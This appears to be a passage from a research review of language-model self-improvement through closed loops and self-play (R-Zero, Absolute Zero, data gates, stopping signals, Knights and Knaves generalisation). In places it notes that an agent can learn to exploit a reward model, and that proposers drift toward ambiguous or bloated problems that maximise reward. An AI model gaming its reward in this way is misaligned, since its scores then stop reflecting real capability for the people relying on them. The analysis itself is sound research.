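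Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, are much more skeptical about self-improvement, but they agree on this point. They accept that processing cannot create information about the outside world and hold that, with finite resources, different search methods can give access to different parts of the available information. In their view, the inequality sets an upper limit but does not determine how close a method can get to it.

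### Telling right consequences from wrong ones

The distinction between facts and consequences does not show that every closed loop can add knowledge, because computation can also produce wrong conclusions. If a model gets each step of a calculation right 99% of the time, it will complete a 100-step calculation without error only 37% of the time. Training on the results helps only if something separates the right ones from the wrong ones.

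Answers to some problems are easy to check. In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, a single calculation confirms a solution, and the rules of chess reliably identify the winner of a game. But a model's confidence does not guarantee that its answer is correct. A model that misremembers a formula may apply it fluently and consistently, and its answers will then agree with one another and all be wrong.

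Zenil and colleagues make a similar objection. If the same family of models proposes the answers, sets the targets and scores the results, a rising score may only mean that the models' outputs have become more consistent with each other. They also point out that a model trained only to reproduce its own output distribution would, in the ideal case, not change. To improve, a loop needs some criterion that favors better outputs over merely different ones.

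Li and colleagues trained a model to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and to judge whether replies met those requirements, then repeatedly trained it on its own previous judgments. They report that it accepted fewer of the same replies in each round, until it rejected almost all of them. They give no figures, so this is only an anecdote, but it shows how the standard can drift even when each round of judgments looks reasonable.

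Chen and colleagues' survey ranks the signals used for self-improvement from most to least reliable, starting with formal verifiers and ending with a model's assessment of itself. They observe that systems with more reliable signals have improved more. This supports the objection, but it is a judgment based on reading many papers, not a measured correlation. Formal verifiers also exist mainly in mathematics and programming, where improvement may be easier for other reasons.

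The check can still come from the model itself. For example, a model that does arithmetic reliably can check its own Countdown solutions using rules already in its weights.

### Schaul's three conditions

The position paper *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) sets out what a closed system would need to keep improving. The system contains a learning agent, and an observer outside the system measures the agent's performance but cannot pass anything back in. Schaul argues that such an agent can master any capability under three conditions.

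- **Feedback:** the signal inside the system is informative, agrees with what the observer measures, and continues to agree as the agent changes.
- **Coverage:** the agent keeps generating experience that is varied enough to include everything the observer cares about.
- **Scale:** the agent has enough capacity and computing power.

Schaul treats scale as a temporary problem and the other two as fundamental. The system has no way to correct the feedback it uses to correct the agent's behavior. When the paper appeared, Schaul thought no existing way of training language models provided adequate feedback. Next-token prediction is grounded in real text but can't extrapolate beyond it, people's preferences have to come from outside the system, and an agent can learn to exploit a reward model trained on those preferences.

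Coverage can fail even when feedback is perfect. A checker that recognizes every valid proof cannot help a model prove a theorem that requires induction if the model never tries induction. The same difficulty arises with problems that a model never solves in sampling, because even with the true answers to check against, it has no correct attempts to reinforce.

Schaul imagines a closed system searching for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It contains an agent, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and the proof checker Lean. The agent earns a reward for each new proof that Lean accepts, and it can also formulate its own lemmas for later use. Over time it proves more and more statements, eventually including the Riemann hypothesis.

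This system has a proof checker, so it is closed in a weaker sense than Qi and colleagues' loop, which has none. Schaul acknowledges that choosing mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback.

### Learning from programs alone

The argument is hardest to reconcile with an experiment in which models learned to predict human text, images and music without training on any of them. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started with two small transformers with random weights. One, the generator, writes short programs. A machine runs them, and the other transformer, the learner, trains to predict their output one byte at a time. The programming language has eight instructions, which move along a tape of numbers, add or subtract one, repeat steps, and read or write a byte. Such programs could carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory.

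The generator has to find programs that are worth learning from. Its reward measures how closely the change an output would cause in the learner's weights matches the direction those weights have moved over the second half of training so far. An output the learner has mastered would cause almost no change, and noise would push the weights in unrelated directions. Rewarding the generator for outputs that are hard to predict would fail, because random bytes are the hardest to predict.

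Cowsik and colleagues trained models of up to about 24 million parameters on as many as 34.36 billion tokens of program output, then measured how well the models predicted natural data. The table gives the results for a model with 1 million parameters, in bits per byte. Lower is better, and a model that assigned equal probability to all 256 possible bytes would score 8.

| Test data | Trained on the generator's programs | Trained on random programs |
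|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Formal mathematics | 3.38 | 7.39 |
| Images | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| Speech (8-bit) | 2.27 | 3.93 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

These predictions are poor in absolute terms, since large language models trained on human text need only about one bit per byte. But they improved steadily with more computing power, and faster than those of models trained on random programs in the same language, so the generator's choices mattered. By round 512 the generator had found programs that print Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, none of which appeared among 164 million random programs.

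The learner could do this partly because it sees the earlier bytes of whatever it is predicting, and can pick up from them which symbols occur and which patterns repeat. In one test, the learner saw pairs of numbers followed by their sums. At first it predicted the most common bytes. Then it copied earlier ones, and its predictions became less confident when that failed. After about four examples it began to get the lower half of each sum's bits right, and after about eight the upper half as well. Training had taught it general ways to find patterns, which it used to learn the particular facts from the test data.

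Cowsik and colleagues express this by dividing what a model learns into two parts. Their equation for the prediction error is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

where N is the size of the model, D_c is the amount of *contingent* information it has, meaning facts about a particular world, and D_u is the amount of *universal* structure, such as copying, recursion and nesting. The other symbols are constants. Self-play increases only D_u, so the error approaches a higher floor than it would with natural data. On web text, ten times as much computing power closed about a quarter of the remaining distance to that floor. This is somewhat faster than published results for models trained on text itself, and Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from natural data. The comparison is loose, because tiny models with such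 high errors may still be learning the easiest patterns. The equation is also an interpretation of the results that the experiment did not test separately.

Several things in this experiment came from outside the two models. The most important was the machine that ran the programs. It made no mistakes, so the learner always trained on a program's true output rather than a guess. People also designed the instruction set and added ten shortcuts for common operations, such as clearing a cell, although the random programs used these too. Cowsik and colleagues chose the reward after trying several alternatives at small scale, and tuned the training settings using the models' errors on web text and DNA. They acknowledge that this tuning let a limited amount of natural data influence the results.

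These inputs contain very little information about English or photographs, yet the models became better at predicting both. So the premise that improving in a new domain always requires new information about it is false. But the experiment doesn't show that a loop could do the same without a reliable check. If a language model predicted the programs' outputs and then trained on its predictions, its mistakes would enter the training data.

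The same structure can also help a model that later trains on natural data. A model with 24.4 million parameters that started from the self-play weights needed 421 million tokens of image data to finish training, compared with 588 million for one that started from random weights. Its lead in accuracy had narrowed considerably by the end, so the main benefit was faster learning.

### What survives of the argument

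The argument holds fully for facts. A model in a closed loop cannot learn a fact that its weights and questions neither contain nor imply, however good its own feedback becomes.

Information theory sets no useful limit on a model's ability to work out the consequences of what it already knows. A closed loop's gains depend on whether the model ever produces the right answer and whether its own signals favor that answer over the wrong ones. Only experiments can settle this, and the results will vary with the model, the signal and the subject. The statement by He and colleagues that such training is "limited by what the model already knows" is therefore true if knowledge includes everything that follows from what the model knows. If it means only what the model can already answer, the statement may still be right about training on votes and confidence, but it does not follow from the data-processing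 inequality.

Even oracle training adds little outside knowledge. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, and at the settings given earlier, DeepSeek-AI's whole run produced about 5.3 million such marks, or less than 0.7 megabytes of outside information about the answers. So if oracle training on mathematics works better than a closed loop, the likely reason is that the answer key doesn't share the model's mistakes. A mathematics answer key also contains no facts about history or medicine, so the argument gives no reason to expect a model trained with one to do better on questions that depend on such facts than a model trained on its own votes.

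## When the model writes its own problems

A model needs questions to work out the consequences of what it knows, and it can't learn any more from a fixed list once it always gives the same answer to each question. In self-play, the model keeps writing new problems as the *proposer* and answers them as the *solver*.

Self-play addresses one of Schaul's conditions for a closed system that keeps improving: coverage, the need for experience that stays varied. It does not solve the problem of feedback, since something still has to mark the answers. The two best-known designs differ mainly in how they mark them. R-Zero uses a vote, which makes it a closed loop that doesn't even need a supplied list of questions, while Absolute Zero uses a Python interpreter.

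### R-Zero: answers by vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver. Each round has four steps.

1. The proposer writes mathematics questions from a fixed prompt. The solver, frozen for now, answers each question ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
2. GRPO updates the proposer, with a reward that is highest when half of the answers match the pseudo-label.
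3. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and the program keeps the questions on which three to seven answers match the pseudo-label.
4. The solver trains on these questions, with a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.

If p is the share of answers that match the pseudo-label, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|

A question should teach the solver the most when about half of the solver's responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, because the rewards vary most at that split. To discourage repetition, the program groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in the group. For example, a question in a group of 32 from a batch of 128 loses 0.25.

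Training the proposer improved the results. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks before training, 45.0% after training on questions from an untrained proposer, and 49.9% with the full method. In separate tests, removing the repetition penalty lowered the score by 3.3 points, and removing the filter in step 3 lowered it by 1.7.

### Absolute Zero: answers from Python

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one model for both roles and build every task from a program, an input and an output. Suppose a program doubles each number in a list and adds up the results, so that the input [1, 4, 2] gives 14. The model trains on three kinds of task:

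- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Here [7] is as good an answer as [1, 4, 2].
- **Induction:** given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. Python then tests it on further inputs that the solver has not seen.

For the first two kinds, the proposer sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different program and input. Python runs the program twice. If the program crashes, loads a forbidden package or gives two different outputs, the task is discarded. Otherwise, the output becomes the true answer. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and the description.

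The solver then attempts each task several times, and Python checks the attempts. The proposer's reward is zero if all the attempts succeed or all fail, and otherwise one minus the success rate. Zhao and colleagues started with a single program that returns its input unchanged, and note that the model could have started without it.

### Hard problems and ambiguous ones

The two rewards differ most on problems the solver usually gets wrong. In this hypothetical example, the solver answers each of five problems ten times.

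| Problem | Ten answers | R-Zero reward | Kept by R-Zero? | Absolute Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | All right | 0 | No | 0 |
| Medium | 5 right, 5 scattered | 1 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Hard | 1 right, 5 sharing a wrong answer, 4 scattered | 1 | Yes, with a wrong label | 0.9 |
| Impossible | 10 different wrong answers | 0.2 | No | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 5 for one reading, 4 for another, 1 other | 1 | Yes | None if the two runs differ |

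An ambiguous problem might read: "A $100 coat goes up by 10% and then by another 10. What does it cost now?" The answer is $121 if the second increase is 10% and $120 if it is $10. R-Zero's reward depends only on how often the solver gives its most frequent answer, so this problem scores as well as the medium one. Training on it makes the solver more likely to choose one reading, which does not improve its reasoning.

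Huang and colleagues point out that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or badly posed, so their filter also checks quality by removing questions whose answers vary widely. But a question with two plausible readings tends to produce agreement near one half, where the reward is highest.

The reward also steers the proposer toward questions with doubtful labels. Shafayat and colleagues stabilized training by keeping the questions on which the model agreed with itself most, but R-Zero discards those questions. VentureBeat reported that the accuracy of R-Zero's majority-vote labels, judged against a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third. Accuracy should fall somewhat if the questions get harder, but the solver still trains on the wrong labels.

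Models trained with R-Zero improved at first and then lost part of their gains. The 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average rose from 42.6% to 49.1% by step 45, then fell to 46.5% by step 60. The models with 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters peaked at steps 30 and 15, respectively. All three still scored well above their starting points at step 60. Huang and colleagues infer that larger models improve for longer before declining, but the evidence is weak, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model's scores at steps 15 and 30 differed by only 0.01 points.

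### The data gate

Absolute Zero uses Python both to reject invalid tasks and to mark answers. Pu and colleagues tested the two functions separately by training Qwen3-4B-Base to write short Python programs and predict what they print. They varied three things:

- **The solver's reward** was either a match with Python's output or the share of its 16 answers that agreed.
- **The proposer's reward** was one minus the solver's success rate, measured against either Python's output or the output that the proposer itself had claimed.
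- **The data gate** was either on, admitting only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or off, admitting any readable task.

They ran seven of the eight combinations, then repeated them in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression in that language evaluates to a single whole number. The table gives accuracy on test problems after training.

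| Gate | Proposer's reward from | Solver's reward from | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| On | Python or interpreter | Python or interpreter | 71% | 61% |
| On | Python or interpreter | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Python or interpreter | Python or interpreter | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claimed output | Python or interpreter | 0.6% | 58% |
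| Off | Python or interpreter | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

With the gate on, rewarding agreement produced about 93% of the gain from rewarding true answers on the Python task. Pu and colleagues call both rewards "intrinsic" when the proposer's comes from its own claimed output and the solver's comes from agreement. But the gated run with these rewards was not a closed loop, because the gate executed every program. The gate guaranteed only that each question had one definite answer, which the coat problem lacks, and never revealed what a program printed. That guarantee was apparently enough to make the model's own agreement a useful signal.

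Without the gate, training on the Python task failed in two ways. When the solver's reward came from agreement, its 16 answers agreed almost completely within about 200 steps, but almost none were right. When the reward came from Python, the proposer filled the training set with programs that have no stable output. For example, a program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time, so the recorded output is a poor test of whether an answer is right.

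The small language separates these failures because its expressions cannot have unstable outputs. There, solvers trained on agreement still collapsed, while those trained on true values stayed near their starting accuracy. The conclusion that no reward is sufficient without a gate therefore depends on the environment. Pu and colleagues say that the language's interpreter acts as an implicit gate. The gains there are also modest for a test of only 150 expressions, where each score has a standard error of about four points.

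### When the proposer knows the truth

On the Python task without a gate, a solver trained on agreement collapsed faster when the proposer's reward came from Python than when it came from the proposer's own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They suggest that a proposer with access to the truth writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to settle on a shared answer, right or wrong.

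This explanation is uncertain. Elsewhere they argue that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which suggests the opposite. In the small language, the solver also ended with higher accuracy when the proposer had access to the truth (38% versus 18%). The safer conclusion is that better feedback for the proposer does not make up for poor feedback to the solver.

### How strict the gate must be

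Pu and colleagues also let a fraction of the failed programs through the gate, using the model's own signals for both rewards. Letting 5% through raised the gap between agreement and accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed (67.4% to 66.8%). Test accuracy was still 65.1% when 20% got through, but fell to 0.4% at 40%. An average over a wider mix of tests hid this collapse, because at 40% it was 32.9%, slightly higher than before training.

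They compare this with Rad and colleagues' finding that training improves a model as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Even with a 40% leak, the gate still separated good programs from bad ones, so they infer that self-play needs a much better checker. The comparison is loose because Rad and colleagues studied errors in marking answers, whereas the gate's errors affect which questions enter training.

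In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then had a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 42.0%, compared with 67.4% for a gate that stayed strict. This is hard to reconcile with the small effect of a 5% leak from the start, and may mean that results vary considerably between runs.

A strict gate prevented collapse but did not keep the model improving. In the run with true answers for both roles, accuracy rose quickly until about step 160, then more slowly as the solver reused old tasks, and stagnated after about step 440. When the strict gate was used with the model's own signals, only about 0.7% of the proposer's tasks qualified late in training. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the rule that tasks had to suit the solver's level, because loosening the gate did not admit more tasks until training had already collapsed.

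### Measuring what is new in each round

Wang and colleagues, who proposed Generative Containment, developed a way to detect when a loop is running out of new material. They fit a small language model to all the questions and answers from one round, then measure how well it predicts the next round. The *learnable information gain* of round t is

C(t) = average cost of round t − average cost of round t−1

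where the cost of a text is its negative log-probability per token under the small model fitted to round t−1.

Suppose a round has 50% algebra, 25% geometry and 25% counting questions, and consider only the bits needed to record each question's type. An algebra question takes 1 bit and the others take 2 each, for an average of 1.5. If the next round has 25% algebra, 25% geometry and 50% counting, the average is 1.75 bits and the gain is 0.25. If it has only algebra, the average is 1 bit and the gain is −0.5. When the small model fits the earlier round exactly, the gain equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. In the algebra-only case, the divergence is 1 bit and the entropy falls by 1.5 bits.

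Despite its name, the measure does not test whether new material is learnable. A round of random symbols would be very hard to predict and so would have a high gain, even though it would contain almost no structure by Finzi and colleagues' measure.

Wang and colleagues describe three phases, in which the gain is positive while accuracy rises, approaches zero as accuracy levels off, and stays there while accuracy falls. In the basic 15-round loop described earlier, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. The table shows results on the held-out problems, with eight responses per problem.

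| Round | pass@1 | pass@8 | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Sharpening can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@8, but both fell in this run, so the model was not just concentrating on the right answers it already favored. Wrong pseudo-labels cannot explain the decline either, because the run graded answers against the correct ones. This grading also makes the run weak evidence about self-play, because self-written problems come without an answer key. The paper does not make clear how the run obtained correct answers for them.

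The published methods followed the same pattern when Wang and colleagues ran them for 15 rounds. Both peaked in round 9, then R-Zero fell from 48.7% to 44.3% and Absolute Zero from 48.3% to 41.6% by the final round. Absolute Zero declined even though Python gave it reliable answers. However, it trained on programs and was tested here on mathematics, so its programming ability may have held up better.

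The measure works well as a signal to stop training. Wang and colleagues stopped once the gain had stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds. Across six methods, this rule gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% at round 15 and 47.2% at the best round. Stopping with a labelled validation set gave 47.0%, only slightly better than the rule achieved without labels. The signal is less reliable when the subject changes. In a run that switched from mathematics to programming, it came two rounds after the peak unless they refitted the small model to programming data.

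A warning sign can predict the decline reliably even if a lack of new material isn't the cause. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on correct answers to a fixed set of questions, it kept improving slowly, so repetition alone does not necessarily lower accuracy.

### Keeping the problems varied

Models that write their own questions tend to draw from a narrow range. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, collected 1,000 questions from each of several models and computed a Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct kinds of question in a set. The highest score without starting examples was 12.0. Prompting with a full set of human-written tasks raised it to 29.1. These models had not been trained to propose questions, so the scores measure variety before self-play rather than the effect of self-play.

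R-Zero's repetition penalty does little to widen this range. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies two ways around it. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat them in later rounds. It also compares only wording, so it misses questions that are worded differently but solved with the same two equations. For example, one question might ask how many cows are in a field if its 30 cows and chickens have 84 legs in total, and another how many cars are in a lot if its 30 cars and motorcycles have 84 wheels in total.

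*R-Diverse* proposes a remedy for each: a memory of past questions, with a penalty for reusing them, and a measure of similarity based on the skills a question requires. In Wang and colleagues' 15-round comparison, this method peaked at 49.9% and ended at 45.5%, both about one point above R-Zero. Greater variety raised scores slightly but did not prevent the decline.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. The reward could still favor ambiguous questions if different versions interpret them differently.

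### Practicing recurring mistakes

Varied problems may still not cover what the model most needs to learn. In *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a second language model compares two solver responses, one that agrees with the majority answer and one that doesn't, and describes the first important difference between them. The program stores these differences as causes of error, and the proposer writes questions about the most frequent ones.

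For example, one response solved an equation with logarithms but didn't check whether both solutions were valid. A later question on the same weakness asked for the sum of the solutions to √(x + 6) = x. Squaring both sides gives 3 and −2, but only 3 satisfies the original equation. An earlier version of the solver answered 1, the sum of both numbers, and a later version answered 3.

Wei and colleagues also drop questions where the leading answer has less than 1.6 times as many votes as the second. This would remove the coat problem, where the vote was 5 to 4, but keep the hard problem in the earlier table, where five answers shared the same mistake and no other answer had more than one vote.

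With Qwen3-8B-Base, the full method's average on five mathematics benchmarks peaked at 72.3% in round 5 and fell to 71.4% by round 7. Without the stored causes of error, the average peaked at 69.5% in round 3 and fell to 68.0%. Targeting practice at those causes therefore produced a higher and later peak but did not prevent the decline.

The quality of the pseudo-labels may help explain this. Wei and colleagues had people verify the answers to 200 model-written questions. For a solver trained with neither the stored causes nor the vote-lead filter, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 83% after the first round to 65% after the fifth. The fifth-round share was 72% with the stored causes and 75% with both additions.

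The second model brings in outside knowledge, and 600 labelled questions were used to choose which version of the solver to report, so the method is not a closed loop. It also still judges progress by agreement, and counts a weakness as mastered once the average agreement on its questions reaches 70%. A mistake that the solver makes consistently could therefore count as mastered too.

### Stepping stones to unsolved theorems

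A model can also write problems that serve as steps toward ones it never solves. In ordinary training, it learns nothing from those unsolved problems. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) began with 3,323 theorems for the proof checker Lean and a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained extensively on such proofs.

For each unsolved theorem, the proposer writes a related but easier one. The solver attempts both, and Lean checks the proofs. The Guide, a frozen copy of the starting model, scores each new theorem on how relevant it is to the unsolved theorem and how cleanly it is stated. The proposer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score, which is normally one minus the solver's success rate on the new theorem. The difficulty score is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the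 batch.

Rewarding difficulty alone led the proposer to write needlessly complicated theorems. Without the Guide, more than 80% of its theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times as long as the targets'. These theorems gave the solver more material to train on, but helped it less with the targets.

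Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate the share of theorems that each method would eventually solve. The estimate was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This difference is small, because the estimates varied by about 1.1% when the curves were refitted to part of the data. Showing the proposer the unsolved theorems mattered much more. With neither those theorems nor the Guide, self-play did no better than reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

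The solver's training method mattered too. With one common method, the solver soon gave nearly the same response every time, so it almost always succeeded or almost always failed on a given theorem. The proposer earned no reward in either case, and it stopped learning. Making the solver's responses less varied can therefore halt self-play even when Lean checks every proof correctly.

The full method solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. The comparison somewhat favors self-play, because it had produced 8 million responses by then and the baseline only 4 million. The method also relied on people to supply the target theorems, on Lean to check every proof, and on 2,048 examples written by another model to teach the Guide its output format. Still, practicing on the proposer's easier theorems, which came with no human-written proofs, appears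 to have helped the solver prove theorems that it could not solve by training on the targets alone.

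## Whether gains carry to unseen and harder problems of the same kind

Training a model on one problem also changes its answers to other problems, because all its answers depend on the same parameters. This can improve its answers to unseen problems of similar difficulty, even if the model trained on wrong answers.

### Right answers from wrong ones

He and colleagues followed up their experiment on 25 single problems by training a model separately on each of six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. This training made the model more confident in its mistakes, but its greedy-decoding answers to the two other problems they tracked both changed from wrong to right.

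Sharpening can explain this if it spreads from one problem to another. In the earlier example, greedy decoding missed the most likely response, at 40%, because two others, at 30% each, shared a first token. Suppose the most likely response is right, and training on a different problem makes the model more decisive everywhere. If this in effect cubes the probability of each response and rescales them to sum to 100%, the right response rises to 54%, and greedy decoding finds it. This would happen whether or not the answer to the training problem was right.

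The evidence is thin, and the choice of the two test problems favored a good result. Out of 25 problems, these were the two whose answers had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The highest-reward response to each was usually right, so sharpening was likely to help. A balanced test would also have included problems like the one whose answer had changed from right to wrong.

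The model trained on 32 competition problems with wrong majority answers was tested more broadly, on the 70 problems of AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and accuracy rose on both sets. To select the training problems, He and colleagues took majority votes over 64 responses, but in training they took them over only eight, so one or two of the votes were right in a few early steps. Some of the gain may also have come from the base model learning to give readable answers. There was no run on the same 32 problems with correct answers, so the result does not show how much the wrong labels reduced the gain.

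### Puzzles with more people

Qi and colleagues made that comparison with Knights and Knaves puzzles. In the puzzle about Zoey and Oliver, a solver can test all four combinations of roles to find one in which every knight's claim is true and every knave's is false.

| Zoey | Oliver | Zoey's claim: Oliver is not a knight | Oliver's claim: he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave | Consistent? |
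|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | False | False | No, both knights would be lying |
| Knight | Knave | True | True | No, Oliver would be telling the truth |
| Knave | Knight | False | True | Yes |
| Knave | Knave | True | False | No, Zoey would be telling the truth |

Larger puzzles give a model more chances to make a mistake, and an answer counts as right only if it identifies everyone correctly. If a model got each person right 90% of the time, independently, it would solve 81% of two-person puzzles but only 43% of eight-person ones.

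In the basic method, the model writes eight solutions to each training puzzle, judges each solution 16 times, and learns from pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. In a variant with revision, the model also explains what is wrong with a rejected solution and tries to correct it, for up to four rounds. Each training pair then consists of a solution the model rejected and the revision it accepted next.

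Most runs trained only on puzzles with two or three people. The test had 800 puzzles with two to eight people, so it covered both unseen puzzles of the same size and larger, harder ones.

### Comparing equal amounts of training

Before further training, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model solved 31.0% of the test puzzles. The table compares its accuracy after training on its own verdicts with its accuracy after training on true answers.

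| Training puzzles | Own verdicts | True answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 people, one stage | 40.7% | 46.6% | 5.9 |
| 2–3 people, one stage, with revision | 42.2% | 46.6% | 4.4 |
| 2–5 people mixed, one stage | 41.1% | 48.8% | 7.7 |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 people | 44.8% | 53.3% | 8.5 |

Qi and colleagues report a gap of 8 to 13 points because they compare every closed-loop result with 53.3%, the result of two stages of oracle training. When the number of stages is equal, the gap is about 4 to 9 points. A third closed-loop variant, trained for three rounds on the same small puzzles, reached 44.1%, but there is no three-round oracle run to compare it with.

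The closed-loop figures are slightly inflated because Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for accepting a solution and reported the best, which can't be identified without the test answers. In the two-stage run, the other three thresholds gave between 40.1% and 43.7%.

They also mixed the two kinds of reward, with 2–3 people in the first stage and 4–5 in the second.

| First stage | Second stage | Accuracy |
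|---|---|---|
| Own verdicts | Own verdicts | 44.8% |
| True answers | Own verdicts | 48.0% |
| Own verdicts | True answers | 53.3% |
| True answers | True answers | 53.3% |

Training the model first on its own verdicts prepared it for later training on true answers as well as a first stage on true answers did. When training on true answers came first, it reached 46.6% accuracy. A later stage on the model's own verdicts then added at most 1.4 points, and it lowered accuracy at two of the four thresholds. Perhaps training on true answers had already removed most of the errors that the model could recognize. The model's own verdicts therefore seem more useful for preparing it to train on true answers than for improving it afterward.

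Qi and colleagues credit some of the gain to *curriculum learning*, which means training on easier problems before harder ones. Most of the benefit, however, seems to come from adding a second stage of training, whatever the size of the puzzles. The curriculum reached 44.8% accuracy with the model's own verdicts and 53.3% with true answers, compared with 41.1% and 48.8% for mixing the sizes together, but it also had an extra stage. When both stages used the model's own verdicts and the second reused puzzles with two or three people, accuracy still reached 43.3%. When the first stage used the model's verdicts and the second used true answers, repeating the small puzzles gave 53.2% and moving to larger ones gave 53.3%.

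### Does the shortfall grow with difficulty?

If a model's own signals taught it only how to handle familiar problems, they would capture less of the oracle's gain on larger puzzles. The share they capture is

share = (accuracy with own signals − starting accuracy) / (accuracy with true answers − starting accuracy)

On puzzles with six to eight people, the untrained model scored 10.3%. One stage of training raised the score to 17.5% using the model's own verdicts and to 21.4% using true answers. The model's own verdicts therefore produced 65% of the gain that true answers did (7.2 of 11.1 points). The next table gives the same calculation for the other puzzle sizes and training runs.

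| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage on 2–3 people | 54% | 67% | 65% |
| One stage on 2–3 people, with revision | 84% | 71% | 61% |
| One stage on 2–5 people mixed | 58% | 64% | 47% |
| 2–3 people, then 4–5 people | 64% | 64% | 58% |

With the basic method, the share was somewhat higher on the hardest puzzles than on puzzles of the training size. With revision, it fell steadily as the puzzles grew. In the other two runs, it was lowest on the hardest puzzles, but by only six points in the two-stage run. These differences are hard to interpret because the scores are noisy. In the first row, the closed-loop score on the hardest puzzles has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, about a quarter of the oracle's gain there. The standard deviations also appear to come from sampling one trained model repeatedly, so they would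 not include differences between training runs.

Training the model on its own signals mostly improved it less than training it on true answers. This gap is clear on puzzles of the training size, but the evidence that it grows with difficulty is weak. The gains carried over to larger puzzles about equally well with either kind of training.

Two closed-loop stages doubled accuracy on the hardest puzzles, from 10.3% to 20.6%. The slides by Qi and colleagues state that such training does not improve out-of-distribution generalization, which is too strong a description of these scores. The paper's wording, that the ability to improve on such puzzles "remains limited", fits better. Oracle training was also limited, reaching 28.2%.

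### Larger and smaller models

In one case, the closed loop nearly matched oracle training, which uses true answers. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model started at 47.5% accuracy and reached 52.8% in the closed loop with revision, compared with 53.6% in oracle training. The closed loop achieved 87% of the oracle gain (5.3 of 6.1 points). Qi and colleagues report 98.5% of oracle performance because they compare final accuracies, which include the accuracy the model started with.

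That is still a high share, though oracle training had added little for the closed loop to match. Oracle training raised accuracy by only 2.6 points on puzzles with six to eight people, and the closed loop's gain of 3.1 points is not meaningfully better. Qi and colleagues give two-stage results only for the 4-billion-parameter model, where a second oracle stage added nearly seven points. A second stage might also reopen the gap at 12 billion parameters.

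Other models gained much less from their own signals. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma model went from 7.8% to 8.4% at its best threshold and got worse at the other three, while true answers raised it to 12.5%. Size does not fully explain the small gains, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also improved little. It rose from 17.3% to 19.4% with its own verdicts and to 30.6% with true answers, so its own verdicts gave about a sixth of the gain that true answers did. That share was 10% on puzzles with two or three people and 19% on larger ones. Here too, the shortfall was already present on puzzles of the training size.

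### Why the verdicts fall short

A test on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions suggests why small models benefit less.

| Verifier | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Difference (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B, untrained | 52% | 42% | 0.10 |
| Gemma 4B, after one stage | 62% | 18% | 0.44 |
| Gemma 1B, untrained | 32% | 30% | 0.02 |
| Gemma 1B, after one stage | 36% | 22% | 0.14 |

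The 4-billion-parameter model improved by almost ten points even though its verdicts were only slightly better than chance. This fits Rad and colleagues' result that a small positive J is enough for training to improve a model. Training on solutions also made the model a better judge of them, which gave the next round better labels. Yet the second and third rounds added only 2.6 and 0.8 points. Average judging accuracy therefore cannot be the only limit, and the remaining errors may be ones the model consistently accepts.

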